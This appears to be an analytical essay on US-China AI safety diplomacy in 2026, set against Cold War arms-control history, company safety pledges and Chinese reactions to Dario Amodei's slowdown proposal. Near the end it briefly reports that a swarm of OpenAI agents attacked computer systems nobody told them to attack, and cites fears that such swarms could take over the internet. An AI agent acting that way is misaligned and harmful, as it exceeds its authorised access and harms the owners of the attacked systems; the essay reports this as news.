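Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two governments discussed AI during their trade consultations before Xi's state visit in September, an awkward setting for anyone who wanted to keep safety separate from chips. Trump and Xi then agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while the Chinese government called it the AI dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater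 Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are otherwise nearly identical and schedule the next exchange for no later than the end of November.

The preparations were vague. On October 8 a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese authorities, according to a short Wallstreetcn news item, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* A month later Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a New York speech. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. Even then, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after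 an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by early December, and they may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. The official Chinese account of the meeting, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), doesn't mention military operations. In it Xi says only that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. He doesn't mention chips, though he asks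 both sides to address each other's concerns on trade. Earlier in the year Beijing had been more willing than Washington to announce results on AI, but this time Washington was more willing. By the end of November neither side had explained how the military pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The pledge came three days after the Commerce Department again restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent.

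| Meeting | Result on AI safety | US chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | None announced | China objected; Washington conceded nothing |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | Washington tightened them two weeks later |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to open a dialogue | Licensed chips still not moving in September |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and incident channel | No relief in the published AI terms |
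| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military operations, according to Bessent | Washington tightened them three days earlier |

### McGuire's remedy and the replies from Carnegie

McGuire thinks the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with dangerous models. He points to its efforts to get American technology by other means, such as smuggling chips and "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its own model on a rival's output. He also says leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

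McGuire adds a historical reason. He argues that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened both governments. Within a year, they agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. China has had no comparable scare. The difference McGuire describes is real, though he slightly overstates the earlier failure, since both governments had signed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear explosions on that continent.

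In his view, Washington can let China catch up and hope for the best, wait for an AI disaster to change minds in Beijing, or apply "maximum pressure". He prefers the last option, in which Washington would stop Chinese companies from buying American AI chips, renting them through the cloud, smuggling them through third countries or making their own with American equipment. Washington would still hold talks, but only about safety, and would refuse to discuss export controls. He expects that if China had fallen far behind, it would both sign an agreement and keep it, for fear that the United States would use its superior models to catch it cheating.

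Dulles reasoned in much the same way in 1953. In both cases, it is hard to know when to stop pressing and take the offer. An American government with a two-year lead would need an agreement less than it does now, and McGuire doesn't explain why it would then accept limits on its own companies. Pressure also gives China more reason to make its own chips, and if China succeeds, the controls will lose their effect.

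McGuire predicted that nuclear weapons would probably be the only military field in which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of using AI. Six months later, Bessent announced a pledge covering major military operations in general. If the pledge holds, McGuire was too pessimistic, but neither side has explained it, so it is weak evidence against him.

The Carnegie scholars Singer and Sheehan agree with much of McGuire's case. Singer says Washington should reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises. Sheehan says in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want only looser controls. Like McGuire, both want a dialogue confined to safety. They disagree with him mainly about whether such a dialogue can achieve anything given the current gap between the two countries.

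Singer thinks it can because China has changed since 2024. His main example is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's. Singer therefore wants the two governments to start with model testing. They could discuss how to organize "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. They would not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or specialized knowledge in fields like biology.

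Sheehan doesn't expect binding agreements. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own sake and tells the other something about how it does so. He admits that Americans can't just believe Chinese officials who say they take a danger very seriously. But he thinks Americans can tell from a long technical conversation whether their counterparts have worked on a problem. Such a conversation is a better test than a speech, because an official who has only memorized a line will struggle with follow-up questions. Even so, a well-informed delegation could still represent a government that intends to do nothing.

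Talks about testing could also transfer technology directly, because a laboratory that learns how to test for a dangerous ability may learn something about how to build it. Sheehan would weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. He would share a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. That trade-off is reasonable, but nobody can yet measure either effect so precisely. Where the details are too risky to share, he suggests keeping to broader approaches.

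### A slowdown or chips

If China wanted to slow the United States down, it would use the talks to ask for limits on training or delays in releasing models, and if it wanted chips, it would ask for looser export controls. In the published record of the talks, China complains about the controls several times but does not ask for an American pause.

Xi's September visit to the White House was a good time to make such a request, because prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter AI rules. He urged safeguards and human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). American safeguards might have delayed some releases, so the request somewhat favored China. But Xi had already recommended the same things to everyone in Shanghai, and there is no report that he proposed a limit on American models. Officials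 may have asked for more in private.

The evidence that Beijing is seeking chips is stronger, but more mixed than McGuire suggests. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy with a license, because China was trying to build its own supply. He had an interest in making the controls look successful, but if he is right, Beijing isn't simply trying to get as many American chips as it can. It may want better chips than the H200, or the machines for making them. Or its main aim may be to stop Washington from adding new restrictions every few months.

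Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, gives that last explanation in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). She says China needs to halt the "spiral" of export controls, and that Beijing blames the latest ones on divisions within the Trump administration. That gives Xi a reason to stay on good terms with Trump himself. Only days after the new restrictions, Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had never done for a foreign leader. The AI dialogue may serve the same purpose by giving Trump another reason to overrule officials who want tighter controls.

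If so, the talks could be helping China even though the export controls have tightened, because Washington might have tightened the controls more without the talks. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case. China has visibly obtained a dialogue and an incident channel, and American laboratories have not paused their work for either.

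## Signing an agreement without keeping it

A country that signs an AI treaty and secretly breaks it gains an advantage only if the treaty leads its rival to stop, and the advantage lasts only until the rival finds out and responds.

Suppose cheating is worth 1 unit a year and exposure costs the cheat 5, because its rival imposes sanctions and resumes the race. If the rival has a 10 percent chance of catching the cheat in any year, the cheating lasts ten years on average and brings a net gain of 5. If inspectors raise the chance to 50 percent, it lasts two years on average and the cheat loses 3. Cheating pays when:

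**yearly gain > yearly chance of detection × cost of exposure**

Signing an agreement without keeping it is most tempting when the forbidden work is easy to hide, the payoff is large and nobody inspects. Advanced AI could meet all three conditions. For example, satellite photos can show a data center but not what its chips are computing.

American officials might also detect a violation and not disclose it. In the Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China*, the foreign affairs analyst Sean Durns argues that American officials became so invested in Cold War agreements that they were reluctant to admit when those agreements failed. He expects the same with China. He also doubts that US intelligence would catch a violation, since Beijing broke up much of the American spy network in China more than a decade ago.

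### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972 and became a party in 1975, when it took effect. The convention has no inspectors. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

Within about two years of signing, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made vaccines and other medicines. Its scientists worked on weapons using plague, anthrax and smallpox, and tried to breed bacteria that antibiotics couldn't kill. By the late 1980s the whole program, including the army's laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people.

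The outside world had one good chance to discover the Soviet biological weapons program. In April 1979 a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, which killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the US government to give up biological weapons, found that explanation plausible during the 1980s. After the Soviet collapse he led a team to the city, and in 1994 the team showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

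In January 1984 Washington first formally charged Moscow with breaking the convention, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). Much better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the program had existed, and a month later he told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. By then the convention had been in force for 17 years. The State Department believes Russia absorbed the program instead of dismantling it and still maintains an offensive program.

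American hawks are right to treat this as their best precedent. The Soviet government signed a ban, built up the forbidden program and hid most of it for well over a decade. But the signature may not have gained Moscow much. President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive program in November 1969, before the convention existed, so at most the Soviet signature made the United States less likely to restart it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders believed this, they thought they were keeping up with a dishonest rival.

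### The Krasnoyarsk radar and treaties with inspectors

Moscow had much less success hiding a radar. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help run a forbidden missile defense. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of miles from the border and pointing across Soviet territory.

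Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space. President Reagan accused it of a violation the following January. This doesn't fit Durns's picture of reluctant officials, although Reagan had not negotiated the treaty and had no need to defend it. The Soviet Union halted construction in 1987, and the radar never went into service. In October 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet legislature that the radar had plainly broken the treaty. The admission took six years, but the United States had known about the radar before it could bring any military benefit.

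Treaties with inspectors have a better record. Under START, signed in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data on their long-range nuclear weapons and let each other's inspectors count them. The United States and Russia met its limits by the December 2001 deadline, and those of its successor, New START, by February 2018. When Russia later refused inspections and suspended its participation, Washington knew immediately and withheld data and inspections in response.

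Inspection works less well against weapons a government never declares. In 2017, international inspectors certified that Russia had destroyed its declared chemical weapons. In March 2018, according to the British government, Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. An AI treaty could have the same weakness if inspectors checked only the data centers each government had listed.

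### American charges about Chinese weapons

McGuire calls China's record on arms control commitments poor but gives no example. The State Department is more specific and more cautious. It uses the word "violation" only when it has determined that a country broke a binding agreement, and "concern" when the facts or the law remain uncertain. It accuses Russia of violating the Biological Weapons Convention but reports a "concern" about China's compliance.

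The department believes China had an offensive biological program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the convention in 1984, so if the department is right, China broke it for a few years, as the Soviet Union did for much longer. The department's public evidence is thin. The two production sites it names operated before 1972, and it says it doesn't know whether China later destroyed what was left of the program. The department is also concerned about Chinese military research on toxins, including marine toxins that China leaves out of its annual declarations.

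A more direct accusation came on February 6, 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, said that China had secretly carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on June 22, 2020. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American charge that China had violated its obligations under the 1996 test ban treaty. Both countries have signed the treaty, but neither has ratified it, and it is not in force.

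DiNanno said China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. In hard rock like that at China's old test site, a cavity can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, so a 400-ton test might look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The treaty's monitoring network is designed to detect explosions of about 500 tons or more. It recorded two tremors that day, 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak for its analysts to determine the cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal from the region and said it could neither confirm nor refute the American claim.

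In April 2025, the State Department had reported no new problem with Chinese testing, and The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the Pentagon didn't mention such a test in its December report on the Chinese military. Washington may have received new intelligence or reinterpreted what it had. It also had a motive to make the accusation public, because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

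Beijing called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for American tests. Its envoy told the Conference on Disarmament that China had always kept to the testing moratorium, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Chinese officials also reject the State Department's compliance reports in general. In 2020 a Foreign Ministry spokesman accused Washington of "posturing as a judge or referee", Janes (2020) reported. That complaint has some basis, because the department also judges American compliance, and in 2024 it found the United States fully compliant. The Federation of American Scientists also criticized the 2020 report for offering little evidence, in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*.

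China's record on weapons exports is mixed. The Chinese government no longer takes part directly in nuclear proliferation or transfers complete missile systems, according to a Congressional Research Service report that The Washington Times (2026) described in May. But US officials say Chinese companies and other entities still sell related goods. An AI agreement could have the same problem, since companies build most of the advanced models. Beijing might keep its own promises but fail to control its companies, or choose not to monitor them closely.

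### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama promised that neither government would hack trade secrets to benefit its companies, or knowingly support such hacking. The promise didn't cover ordinary espionage. Like the later statements on AI, it was a political commitment, with no inspectors and no penalty for breaking it.

The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by hackers it traced to China had fallen sharply. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. Xi was reorganizing the Chinese military during that period, and the United States had indicted five Chinese officers for hacking in May 2014, so the promise does not explain the whole decline.

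In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later the Justice Department charged two men with stealing data from companies around the world, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing said Washington had fabricated the case.

China may have kept the promise for a time and abandoned it as relations worsened. Or the hacking may have passed from the army to the more skillful Ministry of State Security, so Americans noticed fewer thefts even though many continued. It is hard to tell, partly because a theft breaks the promise only if it was meant to help companies, and a stolen jet engine design is useful to both an air force and a manufacturer. Still, the later American charges make it hard to believe that China kept the promise throughout.

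### What China could break in its AI commitments

China has made few AI commitments that it could break. A statement that AI should be inclusive, for example, is too vague to violate. The understandings between Xi and American presidents are more definite. China would break the 2024 understanding if it let an AI system decide to use a nuclear weapon, but other countries might learn of this only from a defector or after a launch. Compliance with the new incident channel could be easier to check. If a Chinese model caused serious harm abroad and Beijing kept quiet, Americans would have reason to complain, although the reporting rules are still unclear.

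None of these texts restrains American laboratories, so the charge is a prediction about a stricter agreement. The biological weapons case is a good reason not to sign such an agreement unless it provides for inspection, whatever one thinks of China's intentions.

### Company pledges since the Seoul summit

AI companies have made some promises that outsiders can check. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers agreed to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced models, according to the UK government. They had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to name the risks they would consider intolerable, the law firm Freshfields explained. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. The organizers had approached others, whose absence didn't necessarily mean a lack of interest, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and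 01.AI, joined in February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, according to MLex (2025).

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American nonprofit that tests AI models, gives these totals for late 2025:

| Home of the company | Signed | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| Elsewhere | 6 | 3 |

The two American exceptions were Inflection AI and IBM, which had only summarized its existing practices. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, also found that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still hadn't published one by the summer of 2026, and neither had the French company Mistral, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

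All three Chinese signatories therefore missed the deadline for the promise that was easiest to check. But anyone can see that a document is missing, so this was not secret cheating. Three companies are also too few to represent the industry, and DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

American companies did better at publishing frameworks than at sticking to the restraints in them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models neared danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These retreats weaken the most important part of the Seoul commitments, the promise to hold back a model that is too risky.

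Even the published frameworks are hard to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve on 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. The frameworks scored low overall, though Stelling and colleagues thought this might be natural because AI risk management is new.

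In the Future of Life Institute's overall grades for July 2026, Anthropic came first with a C+. The highest-graded Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, got a D-. DeepSeek, Elon Musk's xAI and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute campaigns against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders share its fears. One of the seven graders was Yi Zeng, so the panel was not entirely Western.

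Chinese companies have also made promises at home. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, pledged through a state-backed industry alliance to assess their models' safety before release and to keep testing them afterwards, according to Zhang and colleagues. In July 2025, the alliance's sponsors added a promise to guard against risks from frontier AI and said they would encourage compliance through disclosure and testing, according to Secrss (2025). AI Safety in China reported that 13 companies signed further commitments in February 2026 on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

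Few test results have followed. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine had results out by launch. The count starts almost four years before the domestic pledge, and the companies may have tested models privately. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but hasn't published the results. The figure is therefore good evidence of secrecy but not of skipped tests. The count also excludes American models, so it can't show which country's companies disclose more.

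A Chinese state-affiliated institute tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and in July 2025 rated nine of them medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Zhang and colleagues report that it found two to be high risk. But most of its published results are anonymous, so outsiders can't use them to check whether a particular company kept its word. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a separate set of pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and recommended that companies disclose how they meet each one, in a form others can verify.

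Chinese developers generally treat safety as a regulatory requirement rather than a research priority, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). That may explain why they publish so little, since a company can satisfy a regulator in private. But Z.ai has shown some restraint in public. In August 2026 it said its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights, the files needed to run the model, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). A two-week delay is a minor concession for a company months behind its American rivals, but it is the kind of precaution that Z.ai promised in Seoul.

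## Chinese suspicions of Western warnings about AI

Chinese critics say American AI companies are proposing limits on AI to stop the race while they are ahead. A country that proposes limits while it is behind also invites suspicion, because it looks as if it wants time to catch up.

In a lock-in proposal, the leading state warns of a danger and proposes rules against it that would preserve its own lead. The rules may forbid work that the leader has already finished, or require the trailing state to give up its program early while the leader gives up its advantage late, if at all. The danger may be real, and the leader may sincerely believe that everyone is safer with it in front, but the trailing state has no reason to be reassured by that belief.

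### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, about nine of them. A committee under Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, had proposed that an international authority take over the world's uranium mines and the plants that could make bomb material. President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the idea at the United Nations, and Baruch added terms of his own.

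The Baruch Plan had three broad stages:

1. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium, including deposits inside the Soviet Union.
2. It would take control of mines and plants and send inspectors to look for hidden ones.
3. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge of how to make them.

Baruch left the timetable for later negotiation. He also wanted guaranteed punishment for any country that broke the rules, with no great power able to escape it by using its veto in the Security Council. Acheson disliked this addition because he thought Moscow would see it as an attempt to turn the United Nations into an alliance supporting an American threat of war.

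Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons first and, within three months of the treaty taking effect, destroy existing stocks, which only the United States had. They would work out controls afterwards, and the veto would stay.

Each government had chosen the order of steps that protected it if the agreement broke down halfway. If the Baruch Plan had collapsed after the surveys, the United States would still have had its bombs, factories and scientists' knowledge, while the Soviet Union would have shown foreigners where its uranium was and lost time on its own bomb. If Gromyko's plan had collapsed after the first step, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

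The Americans didn't help their case by exploding two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. That month Truman told Baruch that the country shouldn't throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. On December 25 Soviet scientists in Moscow started up their first nuclear reactor. Five days later the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

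Historians mostly doubt that better terms would have saved the plan. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of Stalin's bomb program, points out that Stalin had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945, and thinks he was determined to have his own bomb. Barton Bernstein blames both governments, since neither would take the risks that the other required. The Soviet complaint about the stages was still fair, since the terms did favor the United States, but Stalin would probably have refused even-handed terms as well.

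### China and the test ban of 1963

Beijing made the next such complaint, about the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed on July 25, 1963. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but permitted them underground. The United States had already carried out more than 200 tests above ground. China would carry out its first test, also above ground, about 15 months later.

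In a statement on July 31 the Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". It said the three powers wanted to consolidate their nuclear monopoly and tie the hands of the countries they threatened. China, which then had no nuclear weapons, proposed instead that all countries destroy all of theirs, and that the world's heads of government meet to discuss how. It was answering what it saw as an attempt to lock in the three powers' monopoly with a proposal much like the Stockholm Appeal.

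Calling the treaty a "fraud" was unfair to its main public purpose, which was to reduce radioactive fallout. Fallout from the tests was getting into milk and children's teeth, and underground tests spread far less of it. But the Chinese were right to think that the negotiators had them in mind. Ten days before the text was ready, President John F. Kennedy had told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested, but four years earlier he had withheld a sample bomb the Soviet Union had promised China, and had given the test ban talks as a reason.

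China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which it called a fraud, and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. On the day of the test, it repeated the charge, promised never to use nuclear weapons first and again called for a summit to abolish them.

China's position on nuclear treaties changed slowly once it had an arsenal. Beijing denounced the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes only five nuclear powers, as another superpower scheme, but joined in 1992 as one of the five. It never signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but it stopped testing in the atmosphere after 1980 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996.

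The cynical explanation, that China stopped complaining about the nuclear monopoly once it had joined it, fits China's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 better than its signing of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. By then China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than a thousand, so a complete ban left Chinese weapons designers with far less data than American ones. Beijing accepted that disadvantage when it signed, even if Washington's recent accusation that China conducted a secret test in 2020 is correct.

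This history raises a problem for McGuire's advice to extend the American lead in AI and then negotiate. China refused nuclear limits when it was furthest behind and accepted them after it had what it considered enough weapons. The comparison with AI may not hold. A few hundred warheads can deter an attack however many the other side has, but nobody knows whether AI has a comparable point at which a country can stop worrying about its rival's lead.

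### Chinese lessons from the Soviet collapse

The 1987 missile treaty could easily have given the Chinese strategists McGuire describes the idea that arms control concessions helped bring down the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, while the United States destroyed 846, and the Soviet state collapsed four years after signing it. Soviet generals particularly resented losing the SS-23, a new missile whose range they said was too short for the treaty to cover.

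Chinese military writers speak of an "arms control struggle" (*junkong douzheng*). *Silent Contest*, a film by the People's Liberation Army's National Defense University that leaked onto the Chinese internet in 2013, went further. It blamed American subversion for the Soviet collapse and treated even military exchanges with the United States as a means of infiltrating China. An officer who believed this would be wary of an AI safety dialogue whatever its agenda.

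But neither the phrase nor the film amounts to a theory that missile cuts destroyed the Soviet Union. In a December 2012 speech to officials, extracts of which circulated widely, Xi Jinping blamed the collapse on wavering ideals and the Soviet party's loss of control over its army, and complained that nobody had been man enough to resist. Chinese scholars also often blame the cost of the arms race. McGuire's strategists may be influential, but a government that had drawn the scholars' lesson would have a reason to want arms control.

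### What Amodei proposed in September 2026

Anthropic asked Washington to hold China back months before it asked anybody to slow down. In a paper on May 14, Anthropic described two possible versions of 2028. In the version it preferred, democracies had won a "commanding lead" by tightening chip controls and disrupting Chinese efforts to distill American models. In the other, China was nearly level, and Anthropic feared a destabilizing race. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because it recommended tougher measures when the two countries could have been talking.

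In July, however, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. In August, news emerged that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face.

*What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that on September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because the companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry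 to slow down. Elon Musk endorsed it within about an hour, OpenAI's Sam Altman by lunchtime and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He said AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He did not want training to stop, but he thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

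His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

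In a passage quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei wrote that the democracies' slowdown had to be "limited by the lead" that American companies held over Chinese projects. If the democracies slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and either run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent or gain the power to dominate democracies militarily.

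He therefore also told Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wanted action against unauthorized distillation. If the United States did all this well, he wrote, it could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

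The two halves of the plan depend on each other:

**new lead = old lead − American slowdown + Chinese slowdown**

If the United States is eight months ahead and its companies slow down by six months, the lead shrinks to two months. If chip controls also delay Chinese companies by six months over the same period, the lead stays at eight. Amodei could therefore reasonably say that pacing was possible "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead", but a Chinese reader could also reasonably notice that this depends on delaying Chinese companies.

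### Replies from Beijing and Washington

The *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid in the Communist Party's main newspaper group, responded first, in an editorial on Sunday, September 13. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the editorial called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", packed with provisions to contain China. It still acknowledged the danger. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported its warning that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

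Asked about the essay on Monday, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. He neither endorsed nor opposed a slower pace.

Some reports also said the Commerce Ministry had responded to the essay, and Stan wrote that it had called the essay further proof of an American pursuit of technological hegemony. But the ministry seems to have been responding to something else. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) dates nearly the same words to September 9, three days before Amodei published. The ministry was answering an advisory in which three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It called distillation a normal practice, said American companies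 did it to Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. So the angriest official Chinese statement that week was about a trade dispute, and the official answer to the slowdown was much milder.

Chinese scholars and analysts were blunter. In People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, said it was contradictory to ask China for cooperation while trying to slow it down. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who says he once worked with Amodei, argued that a company whose product will decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation. Liu also said people should take the long-term risks seriously.

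Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, came closest to describing a lock-in proposal. He said in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that the front-runners wanted to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". In Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University warned against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages, but he was also worried that rivalry would leave the great powers without basic safeguards.

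President Trump rejected the slowdown for the opposite reason. On the day of the editorial, he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears. He said the United States was leading China and would stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI, wins". Two days later, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium. Some Western commentators shared Trump's worry, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

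Under Amodei's plan, China would gain if American companies slowed down and the chip controls failed, but it would fall further behind if the controls worked as he hoped.

### How well the Chinese charge stands up

The best evidence for the charge is that Amodei asked for a wider American lead in the same essay in which he asked for a slowdown. His company had argued for a "commanding lead" four months earlier. *Global Times* was wrong only to treat this aim as hidden, since Amodei had stated it openly.

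At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the new incident channel between the two governments and again advocated coordinating with China while "holding the line on export controls". Baruch at least offered to end the American monopoly once his system was working, whereas Amodei wants the gap to grow during the years he considers most important.

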